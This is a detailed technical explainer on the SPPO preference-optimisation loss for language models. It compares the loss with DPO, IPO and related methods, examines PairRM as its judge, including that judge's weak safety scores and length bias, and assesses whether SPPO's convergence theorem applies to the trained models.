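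| Answer | Estimated win rate | Target with the exact log Z of the sample | Target with η/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | +1.6 | +400 |
| Second | 0.7 | −198 | +200 |
| Third | 0.5 | −398 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | −598 | −200 |
| Worst | 0.1 | −798 | −400 |

In the exact update, the best answer's share of the five rises from one fifth to almost one, so its log-probability increases by about log 5, and the other answers' shares fall to almost zero. With η/2, the second answer has a large positive target, and the third should keep its probability. Changing the constant shifts all five targets by the same 398, so the gaps between them are the same in both columns, but it changes which answers training pushes up. For η = 1000, the loss with η/2 is better understood as a different training rule than as an approximation of the exact update.

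Even if every preference were a coin flip, the approximation would usually fail with only five samples. The five win rates all equal one half only if every answer wins exactly two of its four comparisons with the others, which happens in 24 of the 1,024 possible sets of results. In every other set, some answer wins at least three, and log Z for the sample is at least 698 instead of 500.

A target of +400 may be impossible to reach. Because no probability can exceed one, an answer's log-ratio can be at most log(1/π_t(y)). For the earlier example of a 100-token answer with a probability of one half per token, this limit is about 69, and the model would reach it only by always giving that answer. For a 500-token answer, a log-ratio of +400 requires token probabilities to grow by a factor of 2.2 on average (a geometric mean), which is possible only if they currently average less than 0.45. The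 limit is higher for less likely answers. If the 500 tokens average a probability of 0.3, the answer's log-probability is about −602, and a log-ratio of +400 raises it only to about −202, so several such answers to the same prompt could reach their targets at once.

Negative targets have no such limit, because the probability of an answer can always fall further. A log-ratio of −400, for example, means dividing the probability by about 10^174. Training can therefore fully meet the targets for losing answers, but not always those for winning ones.

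If the five answers were the only possible ones, the policy with the lowest loss would give the best answer a probability of about 66%, the second 33% and the third 0.6%. The exact update would give the best answer almost all the probability. These percentages would not hold in a real model, where the winning answers can also gain probability from the many answers outside the sample.

The targets can give each answer's update a direction and a relative strength. At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so the squared loss pushes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its target. The best answer is pushed up twice as strongly as the second, and the worst is pushed down with the same strength as the best. Where the best answer's target of +400 is far out of reach, the push on it hardly weakens as its log-ratio grows, so how far the policy moves in a round depends mainly on the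 optimiser's learning rate and on when training stops.

The exact constant, log Z, would give a much less useful training signal at this step size. If all the answers the policy might give were strictly ranked, log Z would be 993, and only answers that beat more than 99.3% of the policy's output would gain probability. In about 97% of cases, none of the five sampled answers would be that good, so training would lower the probability of all five. Replacing log Z with η/2 ensures that training raises the probability of the better answers in the sample.

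Most real targets are smaller than 400, because PairRM gives probabilities between 0 and 1 rather than certain wins. If the best of five answers beats each of the other four with probability 0.7, its estimated win rate is 0.66 and its target is +160. That target is still more than twice the highest possible log-ratio for the 100-token answer above.

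## How does the SPPO loss differ from DPO, IPO and policy gradients?

SPPO sets a separate target for each answer's log-ratio, whereas most other methods that train on comparisons set a target only for the gap between two answers' log-ratios. Using the gap removes log Z, but it doesn't determine whether the two probabilities rise or fall together.

### Four losses for one pair of answers

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the exact solution of the RLHF problem, in which each reference probability is multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and rescaled. Solving that formula for the score gives

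r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Because log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels from the score differences that Bradley–Terry uses. DPO can therefore fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) also uses these differences but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO) bases the form of its loss on a theory of how people value gains and losses.

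Wu and colleagues compare these losses with SPPO's for a pair in which one answer certainly beats the other. Here a is β times the winner's log-ratio, b is β times the loser's, and β = 1/η. KTO also needs a reference point c, equal to β times the KL divergence from the reference model. In the last three columns, c = 0.

| Method | Loss | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1/2, b = −1/2 | a = −1, b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
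| DPO | −log σ(a − b) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| IPO | (a − b − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KTO (simplified) | σ(c − a) + σ(b − c) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| SPPO | (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The first of these columns shows the start of training. In the last column, both answers have lost probability, the loser more than the winner. With η = 10, the winner's probability has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. Yet IPO's loss is zero, and DPO's is the same as in the middle column, where the winner has gained probability. KTO's loss is lower than at the start, while SPPO's is nine times higher.

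Expanding the squares shows where the difference comes from:

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½ · (a − b − 1)² + ½ · (a + b)².

The first term is half the IPO loss. The second penalises any change in the sum of the two log-ratios, so SPPO sets a target for each log-ratio and not just for the difference between them. In the last column, the first term is zero and the second is 9/2.

In training, SPPO sets its targets from each answer's win rate against several samples, which gives information that the gap between two answers' win rates does not. Suppose two answers to one prompt have win rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and two answers to another have 0.4 and 0.2. Both gaps are 0.2, so a regression on gaps has the same target for both pairs. SPPO instead raises the probability of both answers in the first pair and lowers it for both in the second.

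### How a winner can lose probability

Wu and colleagues consider the level term particularly important when each prompt has only one pair. They cite a 2024 result by Pal and colleagues, which they summarise as DPO lowering the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same result more strongly, stating that DPO can reduce the winner's probability, especially when the two answers are similar.

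This can happen because both answers depend on the same network weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities with respect to those weights. A small DPO or IPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, which changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

If the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is larger, the result can be negative. In that case, lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's.

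*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives a similarity score with the same structure. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed internal representations, minus the squared norm of the winner's sum. In the paper's experiments, it identified which training pairs did most to lower the winners' probabilities, while other similarity measures did not.

SPPO's first step has the same weakness. At a = b = 0, its loss pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal strength, as DPO and IPO do. The level term has no effect until the log-ratios have moved, and its strength then depends on η. If the winner's log-ratio has drifted to −50 and the loser's to −100, SPPO with η = 10 pushes both answers back up. With η = 1000, the value Wu and colleagues used, a is only −0.05 and b is −0.1, so SPPO pushes the winner up with strength 1.1 and the loser down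 with strength 0.8. Half the IPO loss would give 0.95 for each. The correction is therefore small at the published step size, unless the log-ratios move by hundreds.

### Does the fall harm models?

A drop in the winner's probability is not always a fault. If the policy can give much better answers than the sampled winner, the exact multiplicative-weights update also lowers the winner's probability. Whether the drop is harmful depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if those answers are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

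They showed both kinds with a simple test. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt. At its lowest point, the probability of the preferred answer had dropped by 0.21 to 0.96, depending on the model and the pair of answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while variants such as lower-case "yes" gained the most. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. IPO produced similar results.

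The effect also appeared in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the winner's probability. This suggests that the choice of pairs can matter more than correcting the loss.

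Later papers report the same pattern in other settings. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the winner's log-ratio under DPO rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of close paraphrases of the winner, and suggests that this may contribute to the fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats the problem as critical.

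Wu and colleagues were therefore right to worry about the winner's probability. But this evidence concerns DPO and IPO, so it supports the reason for including SPPO's level term more than it shows that the term works. Razin and colleagues' theory doesn't cover SPPO, because it applies only to losses that depend solely on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

### Cancelling the normaliser or guessing it

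Two methods from April 2024 start from the same update as SPPO but cancel log Z. Writing the log-ratio equation for two answers y and y′ and subtracting one from the other gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π_{t+1}(y′) / π_t(y′)) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) square the difference between the two sides, with a general reward in place of the win rate. They show that a perfect fit on every pair recovers the exact update. Each answer's log-ratio must then equal η times its reward plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number must be −log Z because probabilities add up to one.

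*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) turns both sides into probabilities with the function σ and uses a cross-entropy loss. In practice, Rosset and colleagues ran a simpler version. They thought it unrealistic to expect accurate win-rate gaps, so they kept only pairs with a large difference in quality and treated the better answer as a certain winner, with a target probability of 1. In the theory, the target can't exceed about 0.73, which is σ(1), because a gap between two win rates is at most 1. They rescaled the rewards to account for this. The result is iterative DPO, which repeats DPO each round on new samples from the current policy.

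It also relies heavily on a stronger model. GPT-4-Turbo wrote an answer to each prompt, then scored it along with five answers from the model being trained. A winner needed at least five points out of six, and a loser usually had to score at least two points lower.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the procedure with GPT-4o and tested its parts. One variant left out the stronger model's answers, another left out the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, and a third kept only pairs that the stronger model had won. These variants scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. SPPO did not learn from a stronger model's answers, so comparing published scores would not isolate the effect of the loss. INPO and P3O also train on pairs.

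Cancelling log Z keeps the exact update as the target at any step size. But it requires two answers to each prompt, and a finite set of pairs does not fix the overall level of the log-ratios, so the probability of winning answers can fall while the loss improves. SPPO replaces log Z with a constant, which fixes the level and also works with single answers, but the level is only as accurate as that guess. With small steps, SPPO fixes the level while staying close to the exact update. With the published step size, it gives up the exact update for a rule that raises the probability of any answer with an estimated win rate above one half.

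### SPPO as a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, sample answers from a policy, score them and adjust the weights to raise the average score. SPPO fits this description if the reward is the win rate against the frozen policy π_t. With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = average over answers y from π of [P(y ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · log(π(y) / π_t(y))].

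Its gradient with respect to the weights is the average of D(y) · ∇log π(y), where

D(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − B.

B is a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the answer y. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over answers sampled from π, but a good choice of B makes estimates from a few samples less noisy.

For a fixed answer, the gradient of D(y)² is −(2/η) · D(y) · ∇log π(y). Therefore

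∇J = −(η/2) · average of ∇[D(y)²].

Wu and colleagues write η where the correct factor is η/2. This error changes the gradient's size but not its direction. Multiplying D(y)² by η² gives the SPPO loss, with B = (log Z)/η in the exact version and B = 1/2 in the version they used for training.

Wu and colleagues call (log Z)/η the best possible baseline, while Tang and colleagues recommend the average reward in theory and use 1/2 in practice. A baseline that keeps the average of D(y) at zero must equal J(π), which is 1/2 at the start of a round, when every log-ratio is zero, and (log Z)/η once the policy reaches the exact update. With small steps the two values are nearly equal, but for a strict ranking with η = 1000, (log Z)/η is 0.993, so a constant of 1/2 becomes a poor baseline if the policy gets near the exact update. Tang and colleagues justify 1/2 as the mean win rate at convergence,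 but a policy's mean win rate against itself is 1/2 in every round.

At the start of a round, the zero log-ratios leave a particularly simple training direction:

average over answers y from π_t of [(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) · ∇log π(y)].

This is a plain policy gradient that weights each answer by its win rate minus one half. The step size η affects only the overall scale. Wu and colleagues kept only the best and worst samples, which changes the average, so their first step follows this direction only approximately.

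After the first step the match is no longer exact, because the answers still come from π_t while the policy has moved. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as "semi-online" for this reason. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, clips its updates and trains an additional network to predict rewards. SPPO does neither, so it is simpler to run, but with η = 1000 its loss does little to stop the policy from moving far within a round.

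Wu and colleagues say the connection to policy gradients explains why SPPO is more effective than IPO, but this explanation is weak because IPO has the same connection. If the pairs are random samples from π_t, IPO's first step pushes up an answer's probability whenever it wins and pushes it down whenever it loses. The average push is therefore proportional to P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2, just as in SPPO. DPO's first step has the same direction. Gao and colleagues also show that REBEL reduces to the natural policy gradient, a version that measures step length by the change in the policy, if its regression is solved with a single step of Gauss–Newton, a standard least-squares method. The losses differ after the first step, when SPPO's level term begins to act.

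### Credit for individual tokens

The preference model judges only whole answers, but the exact SPPO update also implies a target for every token. Let s be a partial answer, and let V(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(η · win rate) over π_t's completions of s, divided by η. Roughly, V(s) measures how promising the partial answer is, with extra weight on its best completions. Adding a token turns s into s′, and the exact update changes that token's log-probability by

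η · [V(s′) − V(s)].

A token that improves the answer's prospects therefore gains probability. For an empty answer, V equals (log Z)/η, the baseline from the policy-gradient reading. Wu and colleagues derive this result from similar work on DPO by Rafailov and colleagues. It holds only if the loss uses log Z rather than η/2 and the fit is perfect. The loss constrains the sum of the log-ratios in each answer, so the network can learn the credit for individual tokens only from many answers that share some text.

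### SPPO as imitation

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the SPPO loss from adversarial imitation learning rather than multiplicative weights. In adversarial imitation learning, one player learns scores that separate an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner then tries to raise its own score.

SPPO has no expert, so Li and colleagues divide the policy's own answers into a good group and a bad group. An answer with win rate w counts with weight w in the good group and 1 − w in the bad one. The scoring player chooses r(y) to maximise

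average of [w · r(y) − (1 − w) · r(y)] − (c/2) · average of r(y)².

The last term keeps the scores small. Li and colleagues call it a χ² regulariser because the best achievable value under this penalty is a χ² divergence, a measure of how different the two groups are. The best score for each answer is (2/c) · (w − 1/2). With c = 2, replacing r(y) with the log-ratio divided by η gives SPPO's regression. Li and colleagues state c = 1 because their proof drops a factor of two.

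In this derivation the constant 1/2 needs no assumption about coin flips or rankings, because an answer that wins half the time has equal weight in both groups and so its best score is zero. However, the exact relation between scores and policies contains a log Z term, which Li and colleagues leave out when they define the score. Wu and colleagues make the same approximation at a different step. The framework also yields INPO, which uses a score for each pair of answers, and there log Z cancels.

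## How is SPPO run with PairRM as the judge?

SPPO's regression targets can be no better than the preference probabilities they are computed from. Wu and colleagues took these probabilities from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model, and used it to train language models roughly twenty times its size.

### What PairRM computes

PairRM grew out of *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a tool for combining language models. Jiang and colleagues wanted to pick the best of eleven open models' answers to each prompt, because even the most successful model gave the best answer to only 21% of prompts. They argued that scoring each answer alone can miss small differences between good models' answers, so they built a ranker that processes two answers together.

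PairRM joins the prompt, the first answer y and the second answer y′ into one sequence, with a special marker before each. A transformer processes the whole sequence, so the representation of each answer can depend on the other, and the same answer can get different scores in different pairs. A small output layer combines the vector at the prompt's marker with the vector at each answer's marker to produce one score per answer. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a relative score s(y, y′), which is positive when y scores higher.

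Jiang and colleagues tested an earlier version of the ranker in 2023. It learned from automatic metrics that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, and it processed at most 128 tokens of each answer. PairRM keeps that design but builds on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-encoding network from Microsoft. LLM-Blender's model card lists six sets of comparisons as PairRM's training data and gives limits of 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each answer.

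### From a relative score to a probability

Wu and colleagues convert the relative score with the same function that Bradley–Terry uses:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y, y′)).

For example, a relative score of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.70. Under Bradley–Terry, the relative scores around any cycle of answers must sum to zero. PairRM's design does not impose this condition, because the network computes each relative score from both texts at once. PairRM can therefore produce cyclic preferences.

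A judge might produce such a cycle by giving weight to different qualities in different pairs. Zhang and colleagues built test cases of this kind from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In one type of case, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The researchers chose the criterion for each pair themselves, so their four sets of 216 to 363 cases each show how a cycle can arise but not how often PairRM produces one.

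Cycles also disappear if a developer combines PairRM's outputs into one score per answer. The default ranking method of Jiang and colleagues does this by adding up each answer's relative scores against all the others. Applying σ to the differences between those totals would restore the Bradley–Terry assumption for that prompt. SPPO has to use the individual comparisons to represent cycles.

### One round, and one prompt in detail

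Wu and colleagues split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts evenly across three rounds. In each round, the current policy generated five answers per prompt at temperature 1, which leaves its sampling probabilities unchanged. PairRM compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers went into the training set with their estimated win rates.

Suppose PairRM gives the following relative scores for the five answers to one prompt. The numbers are invented. A positive entry favours the answer in the row.

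| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Answer 2 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.85 |
| Answer 3 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Answer 4 | −0.85 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Answer 5 | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.41 | −1.39 | 0 |

Applying σ to each entry gives the probabilities below, and from them the estimated win rates and the targets for η = 1000.

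| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Win rate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.68 | +180 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.54 | +40 |
| Answer 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.46 | −40 |
| Answer 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.52 | +20 |
| Answer 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −200 |

Answers 2, 3 and 4 form a cycle: 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 2. Averaging the rows still gives each of them a win rate, so the cycle causes no difficulty. Training then uses only answers 1 and 5, with the loss

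(log-ratio of answer 1 − 180)² + (log-ratio of answer 5 + 200)².

The three middle answers served as opponents and are not used again. DPO would use the same two answers, but only the fact that the first beat the second. If the best and worst answers to another prompt had win rates of 0.55 and 0.45, DPO would treat the two prompts alike, while SPPO would set targets of +50 and −50 for the second prompt's answers.

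This example also helps explain why Wu and colleagues found so little difference between K = 2 and K = 5. In both versions they sampled five answers and trained on the best and worst. They changed only the estimate of the win rate, which with K = 2 came from comparing those two answers. Answer 1 beats answer 5 with probability 0.9, so its estimate becomes (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70, and that of answer 5 becomes 0.30. The targets are then +200 and −200, almost the same as before. Averaging over two answers halves the distance from one half, but the only opponent left is the one furthest away in quality, so the two effects roughly cancel. The nearly equal benchmark scores therefore show that the estimate can be crude, but not that sampling two answers would be enough, because both versions chose their training pair from five.

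### Settings

Wu and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs with η = 1000, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If a batch holds 64 prompts with two answers each, one pass through a round's data takes a little over 300 optimiser steps. They chose among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by average win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, again using PairRM as the judge.

Most of this procedure came from Snorkel AI, which had released a model trained with PairRM a few months earlier. Snorkel started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as Wu and colleagues did in their first experiments. It sampled five answers to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with PairRM, and applied DPO to the top and bottom answers. It ran this cycle three times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge following this setup, but they replaced the DPO loss with the SPPO loss, which requires win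 rates.

Snorkel's model, trained with an ordinary DPO loss through repeated sampling and ranking with PairRM, won 30.2% of its AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, before any correction for length. On the same measure, Wu and colleagues report 14.7% for the starting model and 31.0% after three rounds of SPPO. Snorkel's method had therefore already produced nearly all of the improvement on this measure.

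### How accurate is the judge?

PairRM looked strong for its size when it was released. LLM-Blender reports that PairRM agreed with human judgements from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, 59% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for random guessing. On another set of pairwise comparisons it also scored 59%, about the same as UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and three points below GPT-4.

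PairRM did less well on a broader test, *RewardBench* (2024), which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing gets 50%.

| Category | PairRM | ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.2 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 52.2 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 40.1 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 49.0 | 97.3 |
| Overall | 59.2 | 89.0 |

PairRM judges ordinary chat answers well but is close to useless on the other three categories. It therefore suits a project that measures success on AlpacaEval, which consists of general instructions, better than one that aims to improve mathematics or code.

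The safety score is below chance, so PairRM tends to favour the wrong answer. The developer maywell reports in *Better Implementation of PairRM* that it preferred a refusal to a compliant answer in only 8% of the pairs about dangerous requests and 1% of those about offensive ones. If the training prompts include such requests, and the policy sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, SPPO will tend to make compliance more likely.

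Some of these faults came from the training data and its processing. maywell found that a fair number of answers in the data were empty and that the software cut off the end of long prompts, where the latest question usually is. A retrained version without these problems, with longer limits and a different prompt format, preferred the refusal in 73% of cases in the first group and 94% in the second. But its score on *RewardBench*'s hard chat questions fell to 39.3.

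Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it records only which answer gets the higher score, while SPPO uses the size of the probability as well. At η = 1000, an error of 0.1 in a win rate shifts the target by 100, even if PairRM ranks the answers correctly. Later work found that PairRM can be overconfident about nearly identical answers, which is an error of this kind.

Reward models have improved a great deal since. ArmoRM led the 2024 table, 30 points ahead of PairRM, but had dropped to 24th place on the same leaderboard by September 2025 (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). Even leading models score much lower on the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), than on the original. The published SPPO results depend on PairRM, an older judge that few developers would choose today.

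### Order, length and cost

A pairwise judge's result can change when the two answers swap places. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the network's position embeddings, which encode each token's place in the input. They shuffled the order of the answers during training to encourage consistency, but this doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose PairRM gives answer y a relative score of 1.4 over answer y′ when y comes first and 0.4 when y comes second. The corresponding probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60, and with K = 5 the choice of order shifts y's target by 40. If a developer fills in the table by putting each row's answer first, the probabilities that y beats y′ and that y′ beats y may also not add up to one, in which case the game is no longer constant-sum. Averaging the relative scores from both orders makes the probabilities add up to one, and here gives a score of 0.9 and a probability of 0.71.

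Newer pairwise judges have the same weakness, sometimes severely. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge whose score on an instruction-following benchmark varied between 29.6 and 75.8 depending on the order of the answers. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, stayed stable under the same test.

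The number of PairRM runs grows with the square of the number of answers, and judging each pair in both orders doubles it. Five answers need 20 runs per prompt, or 400,000 for a round of 20,000 prompts, while a reward model that scores answers singly needs 100,000. Ten answers need 90 runs per prompt with PairRM and 10 with the reward model. Jiang and colleagues describe a shortcut that goes through the answers once and keeps the winner of each comparison. It needs only four comparisons for five answers, but it gives only the best answer, not win rates. PairRM is small enough to make all the comparisons practical, and the quadratic growth matters more when the judge is a large language model.

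A bias towards long answers is a more serious problem because repeated training can amplify it. Snorkel warned that GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, favours long answers and that PairRM might too. It also reported that its own model had begun to write longer answers after DPO. The scores that maywell lists are consistent with PairRM having this bias. PairRM picked the better answer in 97% to 98% of pairs in two AlpacaEval groups, but in only 76% of pairs in the group that tests for the influence of length.

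A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether verbosity alone can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. It uses school mathematics questions, which can be answered correctly either briefly or in several hundred words. The paper also cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far and harm performance. Length bias in reward models was still an open research problem two years after SPPO.

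PairRM's own length limit adds to the problem. With a limit of 412 tokens per answer, repetition or mistakes after that point don't lower an answer's score. kaykyr's *SPPO*, a copy of the published training code adapted for two home graphics cards, allows answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Some versions of PairRM's software let the answers use the space a short prompt leaves free, but the prompt and both answers must still fit within 2,048 tokens in total, so PairRM could process less than half of two maximum-length answers.

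### Does SPPO avoid external supervision?

Wu and colleagues say that SPPO achieves its results without additional external supervision, such as answers or preferences, from GPT-4 or other stronger language models. Snorkel made a similar point about its own recipe, which used only the prompts from UltraFeedback. Both statements are accurate about the training loop, in which the policy writes all the answers and, unlike in Direct Nash Optimization, GPT-4 does not judge them.

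SPPO's supervision comes from PairRM. PairRM's six training sets include human comparisons of summaries and of answers based on web searches, human preferences collected by Anthropic, and votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. LLM-Blender describes all six as human-preference datasets, but one has "synthetic" in its name, and the ratings in another, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4. PairRM therefore learned partly from GPT-4's preferences, which influence its comparisons in SPPO. It would be fairer to say that SPPO needs no new labels once a preference model has been trained.

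PairRM was trained on rated answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, the same dataset from which Wu and colleagues drew their training prompts. Its training data probably included many of those prompts, with other models' answers, so it may judge answers to them better than answers to new prompts. A developer who applies SPPO to prompts from another field can't count on PairRM judging as well.

The held-out prompts used to choose checkpoints also came from UltraFeedback. They can show whether a policy has merely memorised its training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit PairRM. If PairRM favours length, the checkpoint with the longest answers will tend to look best.

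## Does the convergence guarantee cover the models that were trained?

None of the trained models meets the theorem's conditions, though some of the differences matter more than others. The theorem applies to the average of many policies, each produced from the previous one by an exact update with a small step. Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds with a step size of 1000 and benchmarked the policy from each round.

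### Exact updates

The theorem assumes that every round minimises the loss exactly. In the experiments, each round made one pass through about 20,000 prompts, and the next round started from the resulting model. The learning rate was set to rise over the first tenth of an 18-pass schedule, so it reached only about 56% of its peak by the end of the single pass. Such a short run is very unlikely to have come close to minimising a loss whose targets reach the hundreds.

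The proof also treats each prompt as a separate game that lasts for all T rounds. In the experiments each prompt appeared in only one round, so any progress over several rounds depended on what the network carried over from one set of prompts to the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents a later variant of SPPO with a theorem that also assumes exact optimisation and covers only the averaged policy.

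The choice of training answers is a smaller problem. The loss in the theorem averages over all answers from π_t, while the recipe keeps only the best and worst of five. This difference matters only if the fit is inexact. If the answers form a strict ranking, a median answer is one eighth as likely to enter the training set as the very best or worst, so training mostly fits the model to answers near the two extremes.

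### Swapping the answers

The proof requires a policy to win exactly half the time against itself, which holds if P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. PairRM's design does not ensure this, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether they enforced it by averaging over both orders of the two responses.

Suppose the judge adds 0.05 to the win probability of whichever answer comes first, and the developer always puts the answer being rated first. The exact update stays the same, because log Z cancels any amount added equally to all the win rates. SPPO replaces log Z with the constant η/2, which doesn't cancel the added amount, so every target rises. With η = 1000 and K = 5, the rise is 40 rather than 50, because the comparison of an answer with itself still counts as a tie.

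A bias that varies from pair to pair is a bigger problem, because the game is then no longer constant-sum. In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) explain that low regret in general games leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over the players' joint choices in which nobody gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. It does not bring the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium.

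### What the bound says about three rounds

Before the approximation for small η, the bound on the averaged policy's exploitability was

E ≤ 1/2 − (1 − e^(−η))/(2η) + L/(ηT).

Exploitability never exceeds one half, so the bound is informative only if T is greater than 2L/(1 − e^(−η)). This threshold is more than 2L for any step size. The figures below are calculated from this formula, not measured.

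Suppose the best opponent gives a 500-token answer, and the starting model assigns its tokens an average probability of 0.37. Then L is about 500 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The bound is uninformative for the first 1,000 rounds, and guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 takes about 200,000 rounds with η = 0.1. The sharper version from Hoeffding's lemma halves that to about 100,000. With η = 1000, the first two terms add up to 0.4995, and the bound can't fall below that however many rounds are run.

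After three rounds, the bound covers only opponents within 1.5 nats of the starting model, such as one that always gives an answer to which the starting model assigned a probability above 22%. A realistic opponent within this range is one that draws five answers from the starting model and keeps the best, which moves it at most log 5 − 4/5, or 0.81 nats, from that model. Against this opponent, three exact rounds with the most favourable step size (about 1.8) guarantee only that the averaged policy loses at most 92% of the time.

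Newer learning rules would not extend the guarantee to the trained models. Soleymani and Piliouras prove that the regret of their rule stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, so exploitability falls as 1/T. For two players with d options each, the limit is about 136 · (2 + log d). If log d is 500, their guarantee needs about 1.4 million rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.05, and it needs fewer rounds than the older one only for exploitabilities below about 0.007.

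These are all worst-case bounds, and the averaged policy may do much better. The nominal η of 1000 also overstates the size of the steps taken in training, because the optimiser stopped long before the log-ratios could reach their targets. If a round widened the gap between two answers' log-probabilities by 4, and their win rates differed by 0.4, the effective step size for that pair would be 4/0.4 = 10, which is still a hundred times the step size in the 200,000-round calculation.

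### The averaged policy and the last policy

The starting model is π_1, so three rounds produce π_2, π_3 and π_4. For T = 3, the theorem applies to the equal mixture of π_1, π_2 and π_3. That mixture includes the starting model and leaves out π_4, the model with the best published scores.

Using the mixture would mean keeping every model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the storage and inference compute this requires prohibitive. With three models it would be feasible but unattractive, because the mixture would perform worse than π_4. The three models won 14.7%, 23.5% and 27.6% of their AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons before length correction, so the mixture would win about 22%, while π_4 won 31.0%. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible opponent, whereas AlpacaEval uses one fixed opponent. It does show why developers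 keep the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why the last policy can move away from equilibrium

When preferences are cyclic, exact updates can take the last policy further from the equilibrium in every round. Let π* be an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability. No answer beats π* more than half the time, and answers drawn from π* beat it exactly half the time on average, so every answer must tie with it. Hence P(π* ≻ π_t) is one half, whatever π_t is. Averaging the log-ratio equation over answers from π* gives

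KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η · P(π* ≻ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2.

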